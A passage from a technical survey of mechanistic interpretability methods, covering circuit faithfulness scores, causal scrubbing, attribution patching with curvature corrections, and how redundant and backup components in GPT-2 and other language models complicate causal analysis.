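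A prediction about new prompts provides better evidence for the account. If the model selects the name that occurs only once, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

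### How much of the score belongs to the circuit?

The figure of 87% also depends on how the experimenters ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to cover
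- whether to start from the clean or the corrupted input
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Varying these choices for the indirect object circuit produced scores from below 0% to above 100%. Resampled values gave lower scores than means, and ablating at all token positions gave lower scores than ablating only at those the circuit specifies. The circuit is defined as specific connections at specific positions, so the test that best matches this definition ablates all other connections at those positions. The median score in that test was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does.

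A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Some single-prompt scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit that matches the model on average may therefore match it poorly on many individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the spread and the worst cases.

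Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a known program, so there should be no dispute about the correct circuit. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection is essential under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but unnecessary under resampling, which replaces it with identical information. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one and found that three automatic discovery methods, which used resampling or an approximation to it, failed to recover it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and compared all three with the resampling circuit, which each method recovered perfectly.

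The choice of ablation again sets the contrast on the cause side. With zero ablation, the circuit includes the components that lead GPT-2 to predict a name at all. Replacing activations with their mean over three-name prompts preserves that information, so the circuit includes only the components that determine which name it predicts. Both circuits can be correct, but they explain different things, and a faithfulness score means little unless it is reported with the contrast used.

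### Scrubbing a whole hypothesis

A circuit identifies which components matter, and a fuller hypothesis also describes what each one computes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows how to check such a hypothesis with a single test.

The researcher draws a simple graph of the proposed computation and matches each node to a part of the network. In Redwood's illustration, the input is a list of three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, D computes whether either check succeeded, and C doesn't matter. If this is right, two kinds of activation replacement should preserve the network's behavior. On the input (5, 6, 7), A can take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both, and C can take its activation from any input.

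The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node treated as important in the hypothesis, it picks a random input on which that node has the same proposed value, then repeats the procedure for everything feeding into the node. Parts treated as unimportant get activations from arbitrary inputs. All the replacements happen in the same run, and the researcher measures how much of the network's performance remains.

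Redwood first tested a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. They claimed that three heads pass the important information to the output, and made more specific claims about what those heads read. The model kept 88% of its performance when they tested the basic claim together with the specific claim about two of the heads, 84% with the claim about the third head instead, and 72% with both. In the test with both, a single run mixed activations from as many as 51 inputs. In a two-layer language model, they tested the standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict what followed it. The model kept only 35% of its performance under the simple version of this account, but 86% after Redwood added other routes for information to reach those heads.

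A high score still doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. If every plural noun in the dataset ends in "s", the hypotheses "this component detects plurals" and "this component detects a final s" allow the same replacements, so they get the same score. Scores can also be too high when a hypothesis omits components that oppose the behaviour, such as the negative name movers, because scrubbing them may improve performance.

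Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability work. He thinks few others adopted it partly because it makes explanations look bad, and he believes they are bad. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Another commenter replied that the method had since confirmed several accounts of small models. Those models were toy or tiny networks, so the two views are compatible.

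### When a chain of causes is not a cause

It is tempting to read a circuit diagram as a chain, so that if A affects B and B affects C, then A must affect C. That inference is invalid. Let

$$B = A, \qquad C = B - A.$$

If $A = 1$, then $B = 1$ and $C = 0$. Setting $A$ to 0 changes $B$, so $B$ depends on $A$. Setting $B$ to 0 while $A$ stays at 1 changes $C$ to −1, so $C$ depends on $B$. But $C$ does not depend on $A$. It is 0 whatever value $A$ has, because the influence of $A$ through $B$ exactly cancels its direct influence.

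Patching measures dependence, and researchers can't assume that dependence is transitive. Mueller gives a standard example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder anyway. Under Lewis's definition, any chain of dependences makes a cause, so the boulder caused the survival. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause is not transitive, as they show in *Causes and Explanations*. They also report Hall's suggestion that causation by production is transitive and causation by dependence is not.

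Mueller takes two sets of conditions from Halpern, either of which is enough to guarantee that $C$ depends on $A$. One concerns particular values:

1. $A = a_1$ ensures that $B = b_1$.
2. $B = b_1$ ensures that $C = c_1$.
3. $A = a_2$ ensures that $B = b_2$.
4. $A = a_2$ and $B = b_2$ together ensure that $C = c_2$.
5. $c_1$ and $c_2$ are different.

The example violates condition 2, as no value of $B$ settles the value of $C$ without $A$.

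The other set of conditions requires that every causal path from $A$ to $C$ pass through $B$, and that some value of $A$ produce each value $B$ can take. The example fails the first requirement because $A$ also reaches $C$ directly. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, likewise finds that causation is transitive when the intermediate node is the only route. Schaffer's railway example shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose that an operator can set the switch to "local" or "express", but not to "broken", which would derail the train. The switch setting depends on the operator, and whether the passengers arrive depends on the switch, but their arrival doesn't depend on the operator because they arrive under either setting the operator can choose.

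Mueller argues that networks will rarely meet either set of conditions. Many neurons feed into each neuron, so one value of $A$ seldom determines the value of $B$. The number of routes around $B$ also grows exponentially with the number of layers between $A$ and $C$. The whole residual stream after a layer is a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret easily. Exact cancellation should be rare with real-valued activations, so an effect is more likely to be weakened than eliminated. If $C = B - 0.9A$, changing $A$ has a tenth of the effect of changing $B$ alone, and a method that keeps only components with large effects on the output will drop $A$.

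Marks and colleagues used sparse features to trace how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4". One attention-layer feature, the succession feature, promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led into it. Mueller reran the method on the same data, changing only the target from the difference between two next-token logits to the succession feature's activation. The new circuit contained features and connections that the old one had omitted. In his interpretation, early features detect particular numbers, later ones detect lists of numbers, and still later ones detect increasing lists. Another chain detects commas and then commas within lists of numbers.

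Mueller calls the case an anecdote, and he labelled the features by hand, but it shows that a component that plays a role can be missing from a circuit because of the output the researcher chose. The omitted features help explain why the succession feature was active, even though they weren't detected as causes of "4" rather than another token. Wang and colleagues judged every step of their backward search by the final logit difference, so their circuit could have similar gaps.

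Including every local cause would make the graph unreadable. Mueller's new circuit also contained features for numbered citations, which probably reflect the particular texts in the dataset. He suggests keeping some local causes when predicting how a model will generalise, and using varied data to filter out incidental ones. The components that change the output may be enough for someone who only wants to edit or prune the model.

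### Estimating effects with gradients

Path patching tests one sender and receiver at a time, and GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Larger models have far more, so most automated searches estimate the effects instead. The usual method is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023.

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the base input, $a + \delta$ its activation on the source input, and $M$ the output measure. Patching finds the true change, $\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$. If $M$ is close to a straight line between the two activations, then

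$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes, so the estimate is the activation change times the gradient. One backward pass computes the gradient for every component, so two forward runs and one backward pass can score the whole network on a pair of prompts.

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the output is far from linear in the patched activation. Suppose $M$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$, and patching moves $a$ from 6 to 0. The curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.00247, so the estimated drop is $6 \times 0.00247 = 0.015$. The true drop is $0.998 - 0.5 = 0.498$, more than 30 times larger. If patching instead moves $a$ from 0 to 6, the starting slope is 0.25 and the estimated rise is 1.5, about three times the true value. When the network is already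 confident, this saturation hides components that matter.

A remedy is to measure the slope at several points along the way. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the straight line from $a$ to $a + \delta$ and multiplies the average by $\delta$:

$$\Delta = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a M(a + t\delta)\, dt.$$

For a single component this is exact if the number of points is large enough, but each point needs another gradient.

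Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the curvature as well as the slope. They add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Nobody has to compute the whole matrix, because differentiating $\nabla_a M \cdot \delta$ a second time gives $H\delta$ directly, at the cost of one more backward pass. If the change is large, they split it into equal steps and recompute both terms at each one. On the sigmoid the methods compare as follows:

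| Method | Estimated drop from 6 to 0 |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.015 |
| One second-order step | 0.059 |
| Three second-order steps | 0.449 |
| Average gradient at 5, 3 and 1 | 0.497 |
| True value | 0.498 |

A single correction helps little here because the curve is nearly flat at the start and its curvature is tiny as well.

Zhang and Wang found that in real models the curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network rather than the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the local activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting neurons with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

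They measured accuracy on the five components with the largest true effects, as the average error divided by the range of true effects. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
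| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

For indirect objects, five steps removed most of the error in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M the change in activation was so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall the correction barely helped, including in Gemma-2-9B, where the error fell only from 60.8% to 56.9%. Finding out which components recall a fact therefore still requires patching them.

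On the nine tasks where both methods ran with equal compute, five correction steps statistically tied with integrated gradients on seven and did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for models of 8 billion parameters, at about 25 GPU-days per task. By their count, however, integrated gradients with ten points needs the same number of backward passes as five correction steps, which they ran on Llama-3.1-8B. The claimed advantage at scale is clearest for the single-step correction, which is less accurate than the five-step version.

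Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to warn of unreliable estimates. They flag a component if the ratio of the term's size to that of the first-order estimate exceeds 0.3. For the sigmoid, the ratio is about 3. In Pythia-410M, this rule caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. False alarms take some computing time, but a missed component can be left out of the circuit. One of the previous token heads in GPT-2 small ranks 7th by true effect on the indirect object task but 27th by attribution patching. The correction raised it to 12th, which put it back among the 20 heads that patching selects.

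### Where discovery methods stand

A better estimate of each component's effect doesn't guarantee a better circuit, because the components also have to work together. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits to check whether each preserves the model's behaviour, localises it and has no superfluous parts. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed the test for superfluous parts. Two of the six could lose 20% of their connections and still approximate the model almost as well.

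*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares the discovery methods themselves on shared tasks, with a public leaderboard and a private test set. Instead of judging one circuit, it asks each method for circuits of many sizes, or for a ranking of components from which to build them. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, explain its two scores. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the network, the circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of $f$, and the circuit–model distance is the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness:

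$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk.$$

A high ratio and a low distance are both good, but the two measures can rank methods differently. A method whose circuits always score 1.2 has a ratio of 1.2 and a distance of 0.2, while one whose circuits always score 0.9 has a ratio of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1. The first method has the higher ratio, but perhaps only because its circuits leave out components that oppose the right answer, like the negative name movers. The second method has the lower distance, and distance is the better measure when the goal is to explain what the model does.

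No single technique has solved the problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective entries in a competition built on the benchmark combined several methods or filtered out components whose estimated contributions were unstable. Both strategies reduce noise in the rankings, which suggests that noisy estimates were a large part of the problem. In 2026, Saurez and colleagues still described a version of integrated gradients as one of the leading gradient-based methods.

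They report comparable results on three tasks without gradients or interventions. They run the network on each candidate answer by itself, take the difference between the resulting internal states, and look for components whose activations differ in that direction between the two prompts. The method considers only the final token position and ignores normalisation layers, and they present it as evidence about how networks encode answers, not as the best way to find circuits. A component's alignment with that direction is only a correlation. The causal evidence comes from the benchmark, which then ablates the rest of the network and measures what the selected circuit can do, so the result depends on every choice Miller and colleagues list.

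## Redundant and backup causes

Most of the tests described so far change one component or path and check whether the output changes. If a second component would produce the same output on its own, the output stays the same, and a researcher may wrongly rule out both as causes.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller uses another of Ned Hall's examples to illustrate the problem. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on either throw in Lewis's sense, yet it is odd to say that neither rock broke the bottle. This is a case of *overdetermination*, in which two or more causes are active together and each would be enough to produce the effect.

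In a second version, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it if the first hadn't. The bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw, but here the natural judgment is that she broke it and Billy didn't.

Both cases are easy to build in a network. For overdetermination, let two activations feed an output that cannot exceed 1:

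$$y = \min(1,\; a_1 + a_2).$$

For preemption, add a unit $b$ through which the second activation acts only if the first is absent:

$$b = a_2(1 - a_1), \qquad y = a_1 + b.$$

Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 1, and that removing an activation means setting it to 0.

| Removed | $y$, overdetermination | $y$, preemption | $b$, preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
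| $a_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, removing either activation alone leaves the output unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 1. The output columns are identical, so only the internal unit $b$ distinguishes the two cases. Mueller writes that ablating single components would find the preempting cause and miss only its backup. That is true if the backup compensates for only part of the loss, but here it compensates fully, so the test misses both.

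### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Joseph Halpern revised his and Pearl's definition of an actual cause in 2015, partly to deal with preemption. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, state the modified version. A set of variables $X$ with values $x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

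1. The values and the outcome both occur.
2. For some other values $x'$ and some set $W$ of other variables, the outcome fails to occur when we set $X$ to $x'$ and hold $W$ at its actual values.
3. No smaller part of $X$ satisfies the first two conditions.

Let the outcome be $y = 1$. In the overdetermined network, $a_1$ alone fails the second condition because $a_2$ stays at 1 whether or not we hold it there. The pair $\{a_1, a_2\}$ meets the condition because setting both to 0 gives $y = 0$. Neither activation meets it alone, so the two are a joint cause, and each is part of that cause.

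In the preemption network, if we remove $a_1$ while holding $b$ at its actual value of 0, the output falls to 0, so $a_1$ is a cause by itself. Removing $a_2$ doesn't change the output whatever we hold fixed, so $a_2$ is not a cause. Both results match the natural judgments about Suzy and Billy. In an experiment, holding $b$ fixed means freezing a backup at its value from the unaltered run, much as path patching freezes the heads outside the path.

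Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) added a measure of degree. As Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, define it, a variable's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k + 1},$$

where $k$ is the number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on this one. In the overdetermined network, the output depends on $a_1$ once $a_2$ is gone, so $k = 1$ and each activation has responsibility 1/2. If ten activations were each sufficient, each would have responsibility 1/10.

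*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) applies the measure to a classifier with four binary inputs. Changing the first input flips the label, so its responsibility is 1. Changing the second flips the label only after two other inputs have changed, so its responsibility is 1/3. Bertossi points out that the calculation needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Using only these can mislead in cases of preemption. If we treat $a_1$ and $a_2$ as inputs and ignore $b$, each gets a responsibility of 1/2 in the preemption network too, although $a_2$ did not contribute to the output.

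### The cost of testing sets

A researcher who doesn't know which components back each other up has to test them in sets. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 3.8 trillion sets of eight. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing each head in turn on 48 prompts takes 2.9 seconds in total on one GPU. At that speed, testing every set of eight would take about 2,400 years.

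Halpern's definition requires an even larger search, because the experimenter can change each variable, hold it fixed or leave it free to respond. This gives $3^n$ combinations for $n$ variables. Strobel and colleagues found all minimal causes in models with up to 28 variables (about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ combinations) within three minutes per case. They computed bounds on the output for whole groups of combinations and discarded any group that could not change the outcome. Their variables were input features. Using 144 attention heads as the variables would give more than $10^{68}$ combinations.

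Sampling takes less computation than trying every set of held variables. Urbaniak and colleagues average over randomly drawn sets instead of asking whether *some* set reveals a dependence. They acknowledge that this can miss a rare dependence, and that in the worst case finding one takes as much computation as trying every set. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that splits a model's weights into small parts and marks which ones matter on a given input. Removing the unmarked parts, in any combination and to any degree, should then leave the output unchanged. Since nobody can check every combination, the method tests random ones and also uses gradients to search for the one that changes the output most.

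Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, like the one Vig and colleagues used to choose attention heads. At each step, the search adds the component with the largest effect. But in the overdetermined network, both activations have zero effect at the first step, so effect size gives no basis for choosing either.

### Early evidence of self-repair

Backups have been well documented in language models since 2022, when Wang and colleagues found the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

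*Every Ablation Is a Dose* summarises two later studies. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found compensation between whole layers of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model and named it the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs lower the probability of the token the model currently ranks highest. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied such compensation, generally called *self-repair*, most systematically. They attributed part of it to layer normalisation and part to a few MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head but stop when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

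Layer normalisation can compensate for an ablation even without a backup component. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so if the ablation shrinks that measure from 10 to 8, every remaining contribution grows by a quarter.

### Removing the primary heads first

These studies all found compensation by removing something and seeing what changed. Gong and colleagues turn this into a search method. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$ of known components, and the method measures how much more each remaining component matters once $S$ is removed.

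Let $v$ be the list of changes in the logits when a component is removed, and $p$ the intact model's probabilities. The size of the change is the variance of $v$ under those probabilities:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit makes no difference to this measure. The score of component $u$, averaged over prompts, is

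$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(v_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(v_u),$$

where $v_{u \mid S}$ is the change from removing $u$ after $S$, and $v_u$ the change from removing it while $S$ is present. In the overdetermined network with $S = \{a_1\}$, the effect of removing $a_2$ grows from 0 to 1. The effect of an irrelevant unit stays at 0.

Gong and colleagues prove that the second measurement can be necessary. They construct a perfect backup and an irrelevant unit that have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model, so no score based on those three quantities can tell them apart. The extra measurement adds a modest amount of computation. With $n$ candidates, the method needs about $2n$ runs of the prompt set, or 283 for the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that remain when the three name movers form the primary set.

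The test used the indirect object circuit, with zero ablation, 96 prompts and four random samples of prompts. The table shows how well different rankings separate the eight documented backups from the other heads. A score of 1 means that every backup ranks above every non-backup head, and 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking by | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
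| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two effects | 0.941 |

The result depended on removing the name movers in particular. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much damage removing them did. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the score fell to about 0.40.

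A score of 0.941 still leaves many errors at the top of the ranking, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups. Four of them were in the first eight places and six were in the first twenty. Gong and colleagues also found two rankings that identify these backups about as well without removing anything. Ranking heads by how closely their output sizes vary with those of the name movers scored 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the correct name scored 0.96. Neither result contradicts the proof, because the first ranking uses relations between components and the second uses knowledge of the task.

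The method then has to show that the heads it finds carry the repair. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contributions to that difference changed far more:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The other 133 heads gained 1.16, slightly more than the backups' 1.11, so about half of the compensation among heads came from outside the documented backups.

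Gong and colleagues next removed the name movers while freezing the backups at their values from the intact run, which is how Halpern's second condition treats a backup. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of 0.85, three times the original 0.28. The correct name would still lead by about 1.7 on average. Freezing these eight heads therefore reveals more of the name movers' contribution to the lead, but doesn't show that "Mary" beat "John" because of them. Freezing the method's top eight heads lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. The top eight heads in a gradient-based ranking included no documented backups, yet freezing them lowered it by 1.36, which again suggests that much of the repair happens outside the documented backups.

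In a final test on this task, they compared how removing the name movers affects a partial circuit and the full model. The gap between the two effects was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and 0.24 after adding the method's top eight heads. Adding the heads with the largest effects after removal instead gave a smaller gap of 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

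The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In twelve further tests covering four types of primary heads, Gong and colleagues predicted how much each component contributes to the repair. The rank correlation between predicted and measured repair was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12. They also completed circuits of induction heads in eight other models. The heads chosen by their method outperformed random heads in all eight models and the next-strongest induction heads in five.

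### Counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* questions whether components that seem to repair the damage from an ablation behave any differently after it. Suppose an early neuron contributes 1 to the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts half of that contribution, so the output is 0.5. Deleting the early neuron removes both its contribution and the subtraction, so the output falls by only 0.5. A researcher who expected a fall of 1 would report that the network had repaired half of the damage, even though the later neuron followed the same rule throughout.

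A deletion tests a single point, so it can't distinguish this case from a backup that switches on. The study therefore varies the early component's activation in steps. Take two prompts with opposite correct answers, let $m$ be the midpoint of the component's activations on them, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the second prompt minus that on the first. The experimenter sets the activation on the first prompt to

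$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

The dose $\lambda$ is +1 at the original value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the other prompt's value. On this scale, zero ablation is a dose of $\lambda = 2m/\Delta$. If the original activation is 5 and the other prompt's is 3, zero ablation is a dose of −4, far beyond the other prompt's value. An experimenter who uses zero ablation on many prompts therefore gives each one a different dose without choosing it.

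In the main task, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Qwen2.5 and Mistral (7 billion each) judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers disturbed these core neurons and measured how much later neurons and directions contributed. They chose these later components because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". A direction's contribution is how much the correct verdict's lead shrinks when the direction takes its value from the other prompt in the pair, with the core neurons equally disturbed in both.

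The contribution of direction $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A direction with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a *counterweight*, because it contributes more to the right answer as the core contributes less. One with a positive slope is a *relay*. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion applies only to directions selected for their vocabulary. The slopes' sizes correlated with how well the core's output weights align with each direction's input weights (rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82), so the coupling can be at least partly predicted from the weights without running the model.

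Lines fitted to measurements at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation in new measurements at ±½, depending on the model. A curve predicted the new measurements better. Beyond −1 the response levelled off and the lines no longer fit. These results support a smooth, nearly proportional response within the ordinary range of activations, and count against a switch that stays off until the core fails.

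The same researchers applied the method to GPT-2 small, gradually swapping two of the three name movers on 300 pairs of prompts. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, had a slope of −0.886. The seven heads the study labels as backups had slopes between −0.004 and −0.127, for a total of only about −0.32. On this measure, most of the apparent repair comes from a head that normally suppresses the predicted name and has less to suppress when the name movers weaken.

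### Where the two accounts meet

The two studies agree more than their terms suggest. Gong and colleagues call the backup heads dormant, but measured them contributing 0.57 before any removal. They also weakened the name movers in four equal steps instead of removing them at once. The average effect of then ablating a backup head rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The dose account predicts this pattern, unlike a single shared threshold, although averaging over eight heads and many prompts could hide switches that flip at different points.

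The large gain among the 133 undocumented heads also fits, since that group includes the negative name movers. In both studies, layer normalisation plays a small part in the measured effects. When Gong and colleagues froze it, the backups kept about 80% of their growth. In the true-or-false experiments, layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined.

Two studies report conflicting results for head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports a slope of −0.012 for the head, with a standard error of 0.007, which is not reliably different from zero. Differences in method could explain the conflict. Gong and colleagues set three name movers to zero and measured what the head writes directly to the output, while the second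 study moved two name movers towards natural values and measured the head's total effect. The second study also found a reliable slope for all ten heads when it used a different reference run, so its negative result for this head is fragile.

The wider disagreement is about what self-repair is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats the reported backups in GPT-2 as couplings that were already active in the intact model. That seems right about the mechanism, but "counterweight" covers two roles. A head whose contribution rises from −0.5 to 0 has stopped opposing the answer, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.6 has replaced some of the lost contribution. The first affects the output in the ordinary run, so an explanation of that output should include it as an opposing cause. The second matters mainly to an explanation of what would happen if the primary heads failed. Both heads have negative slopes,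 so a researcher also needs their contributions at $\lambda = +1$ to tell them apart.

### Which causes single tests miss

Mueller argues that testing one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes, whichever method the researcher uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about ablation. Although a drop in performance is evidence that the ablated component plays a role, the absence of a drop may not be evidence that it plays none. Mueller adds that the missed components may not be a random sample, because some kinds of feature may be encoded more redundantly than others. If so, the explanations would be biased against those kinds.

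Real activations are continuous, so redundancy usually weakens a component's measured effect instead of eliminating it. Suppose a later unit computes the sigmoid of $4a_1 + 4a_2 - 2$. With both activations at 1, its value is 0.998. Setting one activation to 0 lowers the value by 0.12, and setting both to 0 lowers it by 0.88. The two single effects add up to about a quarter of the joint effect. As Mueller notes, circuit methods commonly keep only components whose effects exceed a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 would exclude both components in this example.

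In 2024 he cautioned that although researchers had found preemption in large language models and redundancy in general, nobody had yet shown a clear case of simultaneous overdetermination. He thought that several causes of one effect would often add up, which would make each one detectable. A convincing demonstration would need two components that are both active in the ordinary run, and an output that persists when either is removed but not when both are. Neither component should respond to the removal of the other, since otherwise the case might be preemption.

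It is unclear whether anyone has shown this since. The indirect object circuit meets only part of the standard. Removing the name movers together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals, but the backups' outputs also grow by about 15% when the name movers are removed. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) comes closer to meeting the standard. In a language model with specially designed feed-forward layers, altering a single unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (units of log probability). Removing a whole block of units did more damage than the sum of the single removals, and the paper concludes that many units carry the same feature. This is good evidence of redundancy in that model, but its architecture is unusual, and the result doesn't identify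 units that would each suffice alone.

### Removing and injecting activations

Mueller's main practical remedy is to test each component in both directions, by removing it where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not. The component counts as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or if injecting the activation produces the behaviour. This test extends Heimersheim and Nanda's pairing of noising and denoising to inputs that have no matched partner.

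The remedy works in the overdetermined network. That network behaves like an OR gate, so injection finds the two causes that removal missed. The remedy takes only twice as much computation as single removals. Gong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hang Chen and others that also combines noising and denoising to recover redundant paths that standard circuit discovery misses.

Injection, unlike removal, tests whether a component can produce the effect. In the preemption network, setting $a_2$ to 1 while $a_1$ is 0 also raises the output to 1. The backup can therefore produce the effect, just as Billy's rock could have broken the bottle, but it did nothing in the original run. Telling an active cause from an idle one requires a further test, such as freezing the suspected backup while removing the primary component. Injecting a high activation may also put the network into an off-distribution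 state, so it is safer to copy a value from an input on which the component is naturally active.

Both tests miss some redundancy. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three activations are 1, and in this run all three are 1. Removing any one leaves two, so the output doesn't change. Injecting any one into a run where all three are 0 gives only one, so the output stays at 0. All the single-component tests are therefore negative, although removing any two activations changes the output and each has responsibility 1/2. Conditional co-ablation would find the other two if the researcher already knew one of them, but the single-component tests can't identify that first one.

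If many units carry the same feature, the researcher can target the feature itself instead of searching through sets of units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* recommends ablating a direction in the activations, which removes the feature from all those units at once.

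## Variables spread over many neurons

Ablating a direction helps when many neurons each carry the whole of one feature. Directions matter just as much when one neuron carries parts of several variables, because patching that neuron may change all of those variables or none of them.

Researchers call this arrangement distributed coding, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated variables *polysemantic*. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) take the idea from Paul Smolensky, who argued in 1986 that networks represent concepts as patterns over many neurons. We may see these patterns only when we describe the activations in coordinates that don't line up with single neurons.

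### Two neurons that share two variables

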